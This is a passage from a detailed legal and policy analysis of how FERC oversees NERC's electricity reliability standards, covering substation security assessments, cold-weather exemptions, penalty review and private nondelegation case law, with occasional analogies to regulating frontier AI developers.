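Moot argued that the usual reasons for courts to defer to agencies also applied to NERC. In his view, NERC and the industry together had more expertise than FERC, and Congress had given NERC the job of drafting standards. NERC's process also offered more chances to take part, including a formal vote. He considered political accountability a closer question, because the president appoints FERC's commissioners and Congress oversees them. He still gave NERC a slight edge, since its voters have to live with the standards and include state governments and electricity customers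 as well as utilities.

FERC had deferred in other areas. In 1996 it adopted all forty business standards that a gas industry body had written by consensus, reasoning that no perfect solution existed. Moot also pointed to the SEC, which disapproved none of the 2,157 rule changes that SROs filed in 2006 and 2007, although it rejected about 12% on procedural grounds. That comparison looks weaker now because the D.C. Circuit has since faulted the SEC for taking an SRO's word in the OCC case.

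Moot suggested that NERC, in return, provide a short summary of the alternatives that its drafting team had considered, with a technical report on important matters. NERC's filings could exceed 500 pages, but they consisted mostly of drafts, comments and replies, and typically included no technical report. Under his proposal, FERC would use its power to order changes mainly for major national problems and leave the details alone.

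Moot anticipated the objection that FERC, unlike a court, employs engineers, can demand new standards, and must by statute decide for itself whether each standard is just, reasonable and in the public interest. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him. FERC also had evidence that NERC's process could go wrong. In the FAC-008 ballot, companies voted down a requirement they disliked even after it had become binding. Moot's test would not have helped, because it applies only when NERC submits a standard. He thought NERC should not have to propose something it had come to consider unwise.

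His gas example also involves a different risk. A poor business standard mostly costs money for the companies that agreed to it, while millions of people who had no part in the vote can lose power because of a poor reliability standard.

The western reserve case would have been close under Moot's test. WECC had a rational argument, since 90 minutes was the national rule, and a deferential reviewer might have accepted it. But that reviewer might also have noticed that WECC had no evidence for its claim about a third failure. FERC's approach made the case easier to decide, because any serious doubt counted against WECC.

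### How long a standard takes

When FERC demanded new procedures, NERC at first drafted a rule that merely required it to send FERC a report if a ballot failed twice. FERC approved a much stronger rule in 2011. According to First and Faugust, NERC's board can now return a draft to its standards committee with instructions, or hold a technical conference and then a ballot that needs only 60% to pass. The board can also have a compliant draft prepared without waiting for the industry to agree.

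Relations improved after that. FERC issued fewer directives, and by March 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819 it had received since 2007. In 2013 FERC let NERC delete 34 requirements that were redundant or did little for reliability, and withdrew 41 of its own outstanding directives. By May 2025 FERC had remanded only three standards, three interpretations and one definition. The number of remands understates FERC's influence, because it usually approved a standard and ordered improvements. FERC also ordered new standards when it saw a serious threat and doubted that NERC would act in time, as it later did for substations.

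The time from a directive to a standard has varied a great deal.

| Subject | FERC's directive | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest components (FAC-008) | March 2007 | NERC had not complied by September 2010 | Over 3 years |
| Effects of solar storms on the grid | 2013 | FERC approved a first standard in 2014 | About 1 year |
| Planning for extreme heat and cold | June 2023 | FERC approved a standard in February 2025 | 20 months |
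| Solar, wind and battery equipment | October 2023 | FERC expects all the standards to be enforceable well before 2030 | Up to 6 years |

After FERC approves a standard, companies get time to prepare before it becomes enforceable. Even the modest western reserve standard would have taken effect 90 days after approval. The first 83 standards became enforceable about 14 months after NERC filed them and 22 months after Congress passed the law. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule that took 20 months to write could be out of date before it took effect.

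NERC's board first used its 2011 powers in 2024, for the standards on solar, wind and battery equipment. Many of these installations can disconnect at once after a minor fault, and FERC thought NERC was responding too slowly. FERC divided the work into three stages, with deadlines in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The industry voted down one draft standard several times because of a dispute over exemptions for existing equipment that would be very expensive to upgrade. With FERC's deadline approaching, the board called a technical conference in September 2024. The drafting team then revised the exemption, and the new version passed an ordinary ballot, so the board did not have to impose its own draft. NERC filed the standard on time that November.

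## Grid owners' own risk assessments: substations and cold weather

Most reliability standards specify what a power company must do, but two let the company make the first judgment about a risk to its own equipment. Under CIP-014, owners of high-voltage lines identify which of their substations could destabilize the grid if destroyed. EOP-012 requires power plants to be ready for extreme cold, but an owner can declare that it is unable to protect a particular plant. In both cases, as with an AI developer's risk determination, the company that would pay for the safeguards is the first to decide whether it needs them. FERC accepted this arrangement for substations in 2014, with an outside check, but objected to the version for power plants in 2023 and again in 2024.

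### Finding the critical substations

In April 2013, attackers fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. The local utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. NERC's standards did not specifically require owners to protect substations from such an attack, and on March 7, 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard that did. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods and filed the new standard, CIP-014, after 77 days. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014; Order No. 802) approved CIP-014 that November.

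Fixed criteria determine which substations an owner must study. They cover substations that operate at 500 kilovolts or more, and those between 200 and 499 kilovolts with enough connections to others. The owner then works out what would happen if it lost each one. A substation is critical if its loss could make the grid unstable, break it into pieces or start a cascade of failures within an interconnection, one of the large networks whose power plants are synchronized.

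NERC's draft counted only "widespread" instability. FERC objected that nobody had defined the word, so the length of an owner's list would depend on how the owner read it. Several utilities replied that the industry understood the word well enough, but Kansas City Power & Light, which had taken part in the drafting, agreed that it needed interpretation. FERC gave NERC six months from the rule's effective date to remove the word or propose something clearer.

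The assessment starts a series of deadlines.

| Step | Who does it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the assessment | Outside verifier | 90 days after the assessment |
| Follow the verifier's advice or record technical reasons for not doing so | Owner | 60 days |
| Notify any other company that runs the control center for a critical substation | Owner | 7 days |
| Evaluate threats and write a security plan | Owner and control center operator | 120 days after verification is complete |
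| Review the evaluation and plan | Outside reviewer | 90 days |
| Follow the reviewer's advice or record reasons for not doing so | Owner and control center operator | 60 days |

The paperwork can take up to 420 days after the assessment. The security plan sets a separate timetable for carrying out the security measures. Instead of adding fences or guards, an owner can make a substation less critical by building another one to share its load. The owner repeats the assessment within 30 months if it found a critical substation last time, and within 60 months if it did not.

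### What the verifier can do

The owner selects the verifier and pays for the work. The verifier must have suitable experience and cannot belong to the owner's corporate group. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs hydroelectric dams, proposed requiring owners to use the body that already plans their part of the grid as the verifier, but FERC rejected the proposal.

In March 2014, FERC called for a procedure that would let the verifier add substations to an owner's list or remove them. NERC instead let the verifier recommend changes, which the owner could reject if it documented its technical reasons. FERC approved this as an equally efficient and effective alternative.

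Suppose an owner studies twelve substations and decides that three are critical. The verifier recommends adding a fourth, because losing it on a hot afternoon could make nearby power plants fall out of step with the grid. The owner can either add it or explain in writing why the verifier is wrong. For example, the verifier may have assumed more demand than the local lines can carry. If the owner's reasons are sound, the list stays at three, and the verifier can do nothing more to change it.

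The duty to record reasons still has some force. An owner that rejects a recommendation without a technically justifiable explanation has violated the standard, even if the substation later turns out not to be critical. The explanation can include cost, but it must have enough objective support for an auditor to judge whether the owner acted reasonably. FERC also expected verifiers to give a reasonable basis for their advice, and said an owner might be justified in ignoring advice that had none.

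Some companies thought the verifier had too much power. The Tennessee Valley Authority argued that section 215 did not contemplate outsiders in an enforcement role. FERC answered that verifiers could not find violations, order compliance or impose penalties. ITC, a transmission company, asked FERC to treat a verified assessment as full compliance in return for submitting to verification. FERC refused because a verified assessment could still be deficient.

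NIPSCO, an Indiana utility, pointed out that NERC's cybersecurity standards did not require outside verification. FERC replied that those standards contained fixed criteria for identifying important equipment, whereas CIP-014 left each owner to develop its own analysis, and that outside verification partly made up for the missing criteria. FERC also thought electricity companies might lack expertise in physical threats and would benefit from people who had it.

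### The proposal to let government change the list

In July 2014, FERC proposed a procedure that would allow it, and other appropriate federal or Canadian provincial authorities, to add substations to an owner's list or remove them.

Pennsylvania's utility commission and a few others supported the proposal, but most commenters opposed it. They questioned whether the statute allowed a government agency to help carry out a standard. They also asked how FERC would give an owner a fair hearing while keeping the evidence secret, and which other authorities would share the power. NERC and several trade associations added that FERC did not need the power, because an owner that left out a critical substation would be violating the standard, and FERC could then order a new assessment and impose penalties until the owner complied.

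FERC dropped the proposal in Order No. 802, saying that it raised substantial policy issues and would consume resources that FERC and NERC could use better elsewhere. FERC instead expected its staff to audit a representative number of owners, and it reserved the option of ordering a more specific method for identifying critical substations.

Enforcement gives FERC less control than the power it gave up, which was to change the list of critical substations. With that power, FERC could have decided for itself whether any substation was critical, which is similar to *de novo* review. In an enforcement case, as NERC described it, the owner has to show that its method was "technically sound and reasonably designed" to find the critical substations. NERC expected regulators to order a new assessment when the owner's analysis was "patently deficient" and the verifier had not fixed the problem, so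 a careful study that reached a debatable answer would probably stand. This is closer to arbitrary-and-capricious review, and it covers only a sample of owners.

These audits matter more because the lists are secret, so outside researchers cannot check them the way Christie and Schultz checked Nasdaq's prices. A list of the substations whose loss could bring down the grid would help an attacker, so owners must protect whatever they show a verifier, for example with nondisclosure agreements. FERC declined to decide whether the standard overrides state laws on public disclosure. Owners keep their evidence of compliance on their own premises, where FERC, NERC and the regional entities can inspect it.

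### What NERC found after Moore County

On December 3, 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. Twelve days later, FERC ordered NERC to study whether CIP-014 covered the right substations, whether its risk assessment was adequate, and whether every transmission substation should have some minimum protection. When NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, presented the results to FERC in April 2023, he reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, 10.5% more than in 2021.

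That figure measures the threat, not the quality of owners' assessments. The Moore County outage stayed local, and CIP-014 concerns failures that could spread across an interconnection, so the outage did not show that an owner had missed a critical substation. Better evidence came from NERC's compliance monitoring. *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), by Ontario's grid operator, IESO, recounts that owners used inconsistent methods and that some had not supplied sufficient technical studies or justified the choices made in them. NERC's *Project 2023-06 CIP-014 Risk Assessment Refinement* adds that the industry was still confused about how to evaluate instability, which owners had to assess.

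An inconsistent method can make a list of critical substations too long or too short, so the inconsistencies do not prove that owners left any off. But owners have a financial reason to prefer a short list, because they must pay for a threat evaluation, a security plan, another outside review and the protection itself for each critical substation. A verifier should counteract this incentive, yet the inconsistencies persisted even though one was supposed to review every assessment.

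NERC concluded that the standard covered the right substations but that the assessment needed tighter rules. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) sets out what the new version, CIP-014-4, would require:

- Each owner must have a documented method, including the criteria it uses to interpret its results.
- It must run dynamic studies, which simulate the moments after a substation fails. A steady-state study, which calculates how power would flow once the grid had settled, can miss instability that develops before then.
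- It must consider nearby substations, because attackers could strike more than one.
- Companies that own a substation jointly must record who is responsible for what.
- Every owner must repeat the assessment within 36 months. This is slightly looser than before for owners with critical substations but much stricter for those without any.

The industry disliked the first draft, which won 11.67% of the weighted vote in July 2024. Later drafts won 47.37% that November and 57.27% in July 2025, still short of two-thirds. Some companies objected to paying a verifier more often and thought an owner with no critical substations should keep its 60-month interval. The drafters kept the 36-month interval. The fourth draft won 79.21% in May 2026, and the final ballot in June reached 80.05%.

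FERC had ordered a study, and NERC listed no directive that the new standard had to satisfy, so these votes did not defy FERC as the FAC-008 vote had. The lack of a directive left the timing largely to the companies that would have to do the extra work. NERC had hoped to send the standard to its board by the end of 2024. The board adopted it on June 17, 2026, and NERC filed it with FERC on July 28, more than three and a half years after FERC ordered the study.

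CIP-014-4 would still let owners use their own judgment. Some commenters wanted it to specify which kind of short circuit, or fault, owners must simulate. A fault on all three of a line's conductors is generally the worst, but the drafters thought other kinds could occasionally be more severe, so owners may choose which fault to simulate if they justify the choice. The verifier's role would not change in substance, according to IESO. Owners could still reject the verifier's advice and record why.

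### The exception for cold weather

In February 2021, extreme cold struck Texas and the south-central United States, and the grid had too few working power plants. Operators had to order the largest controlled power cut in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024). The industry had known since at least 2011 that plants needed to prepare for the cold.

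NERC responded with several standards, including EOP-012. It requires each plant's owner to calculate an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" from local weather records and to make the plant capable of running at that temperature. A plant that enters service on or after October 1, 2027, must be able to run at that temperature for 12 hours in a 20-mile-per-hour wind, or for as long as it can normally run if that is shorter. Older plants have no wind or duration requirement, and if one can't run at the calculated temperature, its owner can write a plan to fix it.

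An owner can avoid some or all of the work by declaring a constraint that prevents it from installing freeze protection. FERC and NERC disagreed about what should count as a constraint and who should decide whether a declared constraint was real.

A hypothetical gas plant has a calculated temperature of 5 degrees Fahrenheit, but its sensors freeze at 15. The owner could heat and insulate them but would rather not pay for it. Under the first version of EOP-012, the owner could claim an exception by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and could define those terms itself. FERC approved that version in February 2023 because some protection was better than none, but it found the exception ambiguous and ordered NERC to fix it.

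NERC filed a second version a year later. It defined a new term, "Generator Cold Weather Constraint", using phrases such as "reasonable cost" and "good business practices". The owner of the gas plant could no longer invent its own category, but it could still argue that a sensible business would not spend the money. It had to justify this in a written declaration, which nobody had to approve.

In June 2024 FERC approved the second version too, but gave NERC nine months to change it, noting that the issues were not new. The grounds for declaring a constraint had to be objective, detailed and auditable, and NERC had to remove every reference to cost and good business practices. NERC also had to receive each declaration and promptly confirm that it was valid, so that no owner could use one to avoid a mandatory standard. FERC ordered more frequent reviews of existing constraints and shorter deadlines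 for repairs, and required owners to get approval before extending those deadlines.

FERC left NERC some choice about how to do this. NERC's *Consideration of Directives* (2025) quotes FERC as suggesting that a clearly defined list of constraints might be preferable, but that NERC could instead set up a process for approving every declaration in advance. NERC combined a list with outside validation.

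### The version approved in 2025

FERC received the third version of the standard in April 2025. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) approved it on September 18, and the standard took effect on October 1, more than four and a half years after the Texas freeze.

An attachment lists what qualifies as a constraint. One constraint is the limited ability of existing wind turbine tower designs to operate in the cold, which applies only to towers made before October 2029 that enter service before October 2031. Other grounds depend on the facts of each case. An owner may claim a constraint if protecting an existing plant would force it to retire early without an acceptable replacement, or if the requirement would make the owner cancel an unfinished plant. The owner of the hypothetical gas plant would now have to show that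 the sensors would force the plant to close.

A "compliance enforcement authority", usually one of NERC's regional entities, reviews every declaration. If the authority finds a constraint invalid, the owner must make the plant capable of running in the cold. The owner doesn't choose this reviewer and can't keep its exemption by documenting its disagreement. Owners must recheck accepted constraints at least every 36 months. They normally have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to add new protection, and must ask the same authority if they need more time.

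A failure in cold weather can also show that an owner misjudged the risk. Under NERC's *EOP-012-3* (2025), a plant has a reportable failure if, for example, freezing reduces its capacity by more than 10%, and by at least 20 megawatts, for over four hours when the temperature is at or above the plant's calculated limit. The owner must then correct the cause and check whether its other plants have the same weakness. If a plant fails twice for the same reason, the enforcement authority reviews any constraint the owner has declared for it.

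Critics thought the list was still too vague. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wanted FERC to delete the grounds involving early retirement and canceled construction. It argued that a reviewer would need extensive financial data to decide whether a plant would really close, and would end up making a subjective judgment. A council of regional grid operators agreed that these grounds were subjective and that the owners and the reviewers might both lack the information to apply them. It asked FERC to require objective documentation.

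NERC had removed the word "cost", but these two grounds are still about money. A reasonable argument for them is that a plant that closes to avoid the expense of winter equipment produces no power at all. The test is also much narrower than "reasonable cost", because an owner must show that the expense would close or cancel the plant, not merely reduce its profit. But the owner controls most of the evidence about its finances, so the enforcement authority could have to decide, as the SEC did in the OCC case, whether to believe the forecasts of a company that wants a particular answer.

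FERC approved the standard with these grounds in place, but told NERC to file data on the declarations every two years for a limited period. The filings must also cover what owners tell grid operators. In 2024 FERC wanted owners to warn grid operators about a plant's limits during any extension for repairs, but the third version of the standard did not require this.

The freeze is strong evidence that owners had prepared too little, despite a decade of warnings. The filings should help show how many owners will make unjustified declarations under the new rules, which the freeze does not show. Plant owners send their declarations to the enforcement authority, and CIP-014's rule about keeping evidence on the owner's premises does not apply, so NERC can compare one owner's claims with another's.

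### Why FERC treated the two differently

The substation standard, CIP-014, required an outside verifier from the beginning, whereas the cold-weather standard, EOP-012, originally let a power plant owner declare a constraint without anyone's agreement. FERC's 2014 answer to NIPSCO suggests that the agency will accept an owner's own analysis in place of fixed criteria if an independent expert examines it. The early versions of EOP-012 had neither clear criteria nor review by an independent expert.

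The owners were also deciding different things. A substation owner's assessment determines where a duty applies, and without one nobody would know which substations to protect. A plant owner already has a duty to prepare for the cold and uses its declaration to ask to be excused. FERC said it was worried that owners would use declarations to avoid mandatory compliance. A substation owner could also leave out a substation to avoid compliance, but an auditor can't repeat a plant owner's judgment about good business practice the way another engineer can repeat the substation owner's engineering study.

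The harm was also more visible in the cold-weather case. FERC wrote Order No. 802 after an attack that caused no major blackout and before any owner had done an assessment under the standard. By the time it considered EOP-012, hundreds of people had died in the kind of freeze that regulators had warned about for ten years.

FERC never gave substation owners complete freedom. In 2014 it objected to the word "widespread" for much the same reason that it later objected to "reasonable cost". Both terms let a company set the threshold while appearing only to apply it. The substation standard has since moved toward written methods too, in response to experience. The remaining difference between the substation and cold weather standards is who prevails in a disagreement. A regional entity can reject a plant owner's constraint. A substation owner can still overrule its verifier, and FERC or NERC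 would have to find fault with the owner's study to change the result.

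## How FERC reviews the penalties NERC imposes

A power company risks a penalty if it breaks a reliability standard, for example by rejecting a verifier's advice about a critical substation without a sound technical reason. Section 215(e) of the Federal Power Act lets NERC or one of its regional entities impose the penalty after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. NERC must then file a notice of penalty with FERC. FERC has formally reviewed very few of these notices, so nearly all of the penalties have taken effect without a FERC ruling.

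### From notice to penalty

A notice of penalty names the company and the standard, describes what the company did, and includes the record of the case. eCFR's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* gives the company 30 days after the filing to ask FERC for review, and FERC can also start a review on its own. If neither happens, the law treats the penalty as affirmed. A request for review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a stay.

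On review, FERC can affirm the penalty, cancel it, change it or send the case back to NERC. It may rely entirely on NERC's record, but the company can add new information, and FERC can order a hearing before an administrative law judge. The regulations generally give FERC 60 days to act after the company applies for review.

The penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take account of the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. A range of amounts could pass that test. According to First and Faugust, FERC announced in 2008 that it would apply the test *de novo* by reviewing the record independently. FERC's duty to give NERC "due weight" does not extend to penalties.

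FERC's power to "modify" a penalty includes increasing it, whereas the SEC can only reduce FINRA sanctions. The first penalty FERC chose to review was one it suspected was too small.

### Turlock Irrigation District

In August 2007 a tree touched a 230-kilovolt power line in California. Turlock Irrigation District, a public utility, and its neighbor Modesto lost 270 megawatts of demand, or about 40,000 customers, according to JD Supra's *FERC Reviews NERC Penalty*. WECC, the regional entity for the West, investigated and agreed with Turlock on an $80,000 penalty for eight alleged violations, the most serious of which concerned the standard on trees.

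FERC opened a review in February 2010 because the penalty appeared "insufficient". Earlier penalties for violating the same requirement had ranged from nothing to $250,000, and no customers had lost power in any of those cases, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Issues Order Affirming Proposed Penalty and Providing Guidance in Future Reviews* (2011). NERC and WECC defended the settlement, arguing that a much larger penalty would be unduly punitive and might lead companies to litigate instead of settling promptly.

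In March 2011 FERC affirmed the $80,000 penalty. The standard had been mandatory for only a few weeks when the tree touched the line, and FERC had given NERC extra discretion over penalties in that early period. This reason for leniency had little to do with how serious the violation was. FERC also announced that future penalties should reflect any loss of power a violation causes, so it would probably not have accepted $80,000 for the same outage a few years later. It rejected Turlock's argument that the outage did no actual harm because no customer reported damage or injury, and it refused to treat human error as an excuse.

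FERC's review took almost thirteen months and left the penalty unchanged, but it uncovered a cause of the outage that NERC's filing had left out. Someone had mistakenly switched off a protection system, and this error combined with the tree to cause the loss of power. FERC learned about the error only by requesting data after NERC had filed the notice, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Provides Guidance on Penalties for Reliability Violations Resulting in Load Loss* (2011). FERC told NERC to file complete records in future, even for settlements. It also ordered WECC to spot-check Turlock and, if appropriate, Modesto, as Power Magazine's *FERC Offers Guidance on NERC Penalty Notices* reports.

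### NextEra's missed instruction

First and Faugust count only one *de novo* review of a NERC penalty, in a case about a Texas wind farm. FERC's *Order on Review of Notice of Penalty* (2015) sets out the facts the parties agreed on. At 11:29 a.m. on October 12, 2008, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, sent NextEra Energy Resources an electronic instruction to reduce the wind farm's output to zero because a power line was overloading. NextEra's operator was busy and missed it. ERCOT had to order wider changes to generation, then telephoned NextEra, which complied at 1:13 p.m.

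The regional entity, Texas RE, proposed a $52,000 penalty for violating two standards that require companies to obey a grid operator's "directives". NextEra admitted that it had broken ERCOT's market rules but denied that the message was a directive under NERC's standards. ERCOT had not labeled it a directive or asked for it to be repeated back.

The case went through four rulings:

| Date | Body | Result |
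|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Texas utility commission, then Texas RE's hearing body | One violation, no penalty |
| January 2013 | Texas RE's board | Two violations, $52,000 |
| July 2014 | NERC's compliance committee | Affirmed |
| March 2015 | FERC | Affirmed |

NERC had not defined "directive" in 2008, so FERC accepted the dictionary meaning, an order from a central authority. NextEra wanted Texas RE to establish what the ERCOT operator had intended. FERC thought the content of the message was better evidence. It also worried that companies might otherwise question an operator's legal authority while a line was overloading.

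One of the two standards referred to emergencies in its statement of purpose, and ERCOT had not declared an emergency. FERC conceded that the wording "may not be optimal" but upheld the violation because the specific requirement was not limited to emergencies.

NextEra also argued that NERC's committee had used the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious test when it should have reviewed the case afresh. FERC found that the committee had not adopted that test, but said the committee's decision could have been clearer and told NERC to state its standard of review in future. FERC added that its "own independent review of the record" supported finding the violations, whatever standard the committee had used. The SEC's fresh review similarly cured a procedural error in Morton Erenstein's case.

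But FERC's review was less independent than that phrase suggests. FERC made its own finding that the message was a directive, but on the emergency question it concluded that NERC's reading was "reasonable", which is deferential language. It also did not have to resolve conflicting testimony about what happened that morning. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well FERC could judge a dispute over technical facts, such as whether a company's simulation had missed a likely failure.

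FERC ruled 113 days after NextEra applied for review, nearly twice its usual limit. Most of the delay came earlier. Texas RE issued its notice of alleged violation more than two years after the missed instruction, and the hearing and appeals below FERC then took more than three years.

### A penalty that a court overturned

FERC's other reviews of contested penalties have mostly concerned legal questions. In 2011 NERC proposed to fine the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power, $19,500 for cybersecurity violations. Southwestern accepted the violations and the amount but argued that NERC could not fine part of the federal government. FERC's *Order on Review of Notice of Penalty* (2012) upheld the fine, which FERC had stayed during its review.

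The D.C. Circuit disagreed in August 2014. According to Justia's *Southwestern Power Admin., et al. v. FERC* (2014), the court accepted that federal agencies must obey reliability standards, but held that Congress must unequivocally authorize any monetary penalty against the government. This was a legal question that FERC's engineering expertise could not help resolve.

### The backlog of minor violations

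At first, NERC and the regional entities documented every violation with the same thoroughness, regardless of risk. Even a minor violation with no fine could require a settlement agreement, the original evidence, a formal repair plan and proof that the company had carried it out. In 2008, FERC added to the work by deciding to review settlements as closely as contested cases and demanding more detail about each violation. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations that year, and a backlog built up.

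In October 2009 NERC filed 564 penalties against 140 companies in a single notice. Of these, 541 carried no fine, and the other 23 totaled $91,000. FERC accepted the filing and agreed that the record for a violation should be proportional to its complexity and importance. NERC then proposed a series of lighter procedures, which First and Faugust describe in detail.

| Period | NERC's proposal | FERC's response |
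|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Report minimal-risk violations in a short spreadsheet, without a penalty, once the company has fixed them | Accepted, with clear criteria, public posting and verified repairs |
| 2013–2014 | Include some moderate-risk violations | Accepted, but senior officers must still attest to the repairs |
| 2014–2015 | Handle minimal-risk violations as "compliance exceptions" outside formal enforcement, and keep them off the public record | Accepted the exceptions, but required public posting |
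| 2017 | Stop posting exceptions that companies log themselves, and allow exceptions for some moderate-risk violations | Refused both |
| 2021–2022 | Replace monthly filings of exceptions with periodic samples, and end fixed audit intervals for major grid operators | Refused both |

FERC was willing to give up paperwork and penalties for small violations, but it still wanted to see those violations. In 2022 it objected that NERC's changes would "remove from [its] review much of the ERO's enforcement" (ERO, for Electric Reliability Organization, is NERC's statutory title). NERC has since assured FERC that it will keep sending every minimal-risk case in abbreviated form.

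These procedures depend on someone deciding that a violation posed little risk. The regional entity usually decides, but the 2015 program also lets some companies log their own minor violations and assess the risk themselves. A violation logged this way is presumed to qualify as an exception. These companies make a judgment similar to that of an AI developer deciding that a safeguard's failure was not serious. FERC allowed self-logging only if a regional entity had first formally reviewed the company's internal controls.

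From 2011 to 2020, NERC publicly posted 1,025 violations in spreadsheet notices of penalty, or about 100 a year, compared with 1,200 reported in 2008. The later figure covers only one type of notice and leaves out the violations that NERC had moved to lighter procedures, so the drop is not evidence that companies broke fewer rules. Cases moved only slightly faster at first, with the average age of a violation falling from 11.9 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013.

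It is also unclear how much the changes helped the grid. FERC said in 2014 that their direct benefit to reliability was difficult to gauge. Ten years later it was still ordering NERC to develop better measures of how well the enforcement program worked.

### The largest penalties

The penalties for major blackouts have been much larger, and FERC has taken a direct part in negotiating them. In September 2011 a blackout left more than 5 million people in California, Arizona and Mexico without power for up to 12 hours. Imperial Irrigation District, a California utility, settled with NERC and FERC's enforcement staff for $12 million, and FERC approved the settlement in August 2014, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Approves $12 Million Settlement for Reliability Standards Violations*. The National Law Review also reported that Arizona Public Service settled over the same blackout for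 $3.25 million without admitting or denying the violations.

Section 215(e) allows FERC to penalize companies itself as well as review NERC's penalties. In the most serious cases, FERC can therefore investigate without waiting for NERC to finish and file a case. The drawback is that a company negotiating with FERC's staff cannot then turn to FERC as an outsider to the dispute.

### What a lack of appeals shows

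Most of NERC's penalties, like most of FINRA's, stand because nobody appeals them. First and Faugust write that the enforcement cases companies have contested before NERC "can be counted on two hands". All but 44 of the 1,025 violations that NERC posted between 2011 and 2020 had settlement agreements.

A company may accept a penalty because it is correct or because an appeal would cost too much. Suppose a company faces a $50,000 penalty, thinks it has a 60% chance of overturning it and expects to spend $100,000 on lawyers. An appeal would reduce the penalty by $30,000 on average, which is less than the legal fees, so the company pays even though it believes NERC is probably wrong. Trade associations told FERC in the NextEra case that many companies with similar complaints had settled to avoid a long and expensive appeal. NextEra had more than $52,000 at stake because it often received such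 instructions and would have to follow the ruling in future.

As with FINRA, appeals do not expose penalties that are too small. Turlock had no reason to challenge its settlement, and the customers who lost power could not appeal under section 215(e). An AI developer would likewise have no reason to appeal a regulator's decision that its safeguards were good enough. Unless the law let someone else challenge such a decision, only the supervising agency could reopen it, on its own initiative.

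When FERC doesn't object to a penalty, that is somewhat more informative than when a company doesn't, because FERC informally reviews each monthly batch of notices and then announces that it will not review them further. The law would let the penalties take effect without any announcement. But this check depends heavily on what NERC files, and NERC's filing left out the mistake with Turlock's protection system. FERC has also said that it does not expect to overturn settlements unless a remand would serve the public interest, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Gives Insight on NOP Reviews* (2011).

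Random samples can include cases that neither side wants to reopen. FERC and NERC sample the minor violations each year, which lets FERC test whether regional entities classified the risk correctly. NERC is also supposed to audit the regional entities, but in 2021 FERC found that it had not completed those audits.

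## How much agency control the Constitution requires: Alpine Securities and horse racing

The law gives FERC 30 days to review a NERC penalty before it takes effect. A FINRA bar or expulsion normally applies during an appeal to the SEC, although fines and suspensions are put on hold. Federal courts are now deciding how far the Constitution allows a private regulator to act before an agency reviews its decision. The main disputes concern a brokerage that FINRA wanted to expel and a private body that polices horse racing.

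### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits the government's ability to give its powers to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) summarizes the two Supreme Court cases about coal that set the doctrine's basic terms.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that based miners' minimum wages and maximum hours on agreements between the largest coal producers and the mine workers. Government officials are presumably disinterested, but the large producers' interests often conflicted with those of the smaller companies they would bind. The Court held that the law violated the smaller companies' right to due process.

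Congress rewrote the law, and the Court upheld part of the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Under that version, regional boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. The producers still had a financial interest in the prices, but they worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance," and the commission decided the prices.

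The Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service more widely available. A private nonprofit forecasts the fund's expenses and the companies' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecasts to set the contribution rate. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court answered that the forecasts could not take effect without the FCC's approval, and that this approval was enough "regardless of how freely given".

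The SEC faced a harder test in the OCC case, which it failed, because the Securities Exchange Act requires it to make its own findings. The question in *Consumers' Research* was whether the agency had the power to decide, not how carefully it had used that power. If Congress wanted an agency to examine an AI regulator's proposals closely, writing that duty into the statute would be safer than relying on the Constitution.

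The nonprofit's role was also unusually limited. It made no policy, and the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and could review its actions afresh. All three cases concerned wages, prices or charges across an industry, and none settled how closely an agency must supervise a private body that investigates and punishes.

### Alpine's expulsion

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the brokerage Alpine Securities and issued a cease-and-desist order against it, according to the National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024). Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. While the lawsuit was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. Alpine could appeal an expulsion to the SEC, but the expulsion would take effect immediately, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

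Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes Alpine's two alternative arguments. Alpine argued that the government had given FINRA too much power if FINRA was private, and that FINRA's expedited proceedings violated the Constitution's Appointments Clause if it was really part of the government. Under that clause, the president appoints federal officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers.

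The district court rejected both arguments. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*, the court held that FINRA was private, so the Appointments Clause did not apply, and that the SEC's power to review every FINRA decision satisfied the private nondelegation doctrine.

On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed that ruling by two votes to one. Expulsion from FINRA effectively bans a brokerage from the securities industry, so if it took effect before the SEC's review, a private body could close a business before any public official had considered the case. The court thought this probably violated the doctrine and that Alpine would suffer irreparable harm. The SEC took 22 months to decide Newport Coast Securities' appeal, and a brokerage that stayed closed for that long could have no customers left even if it won.

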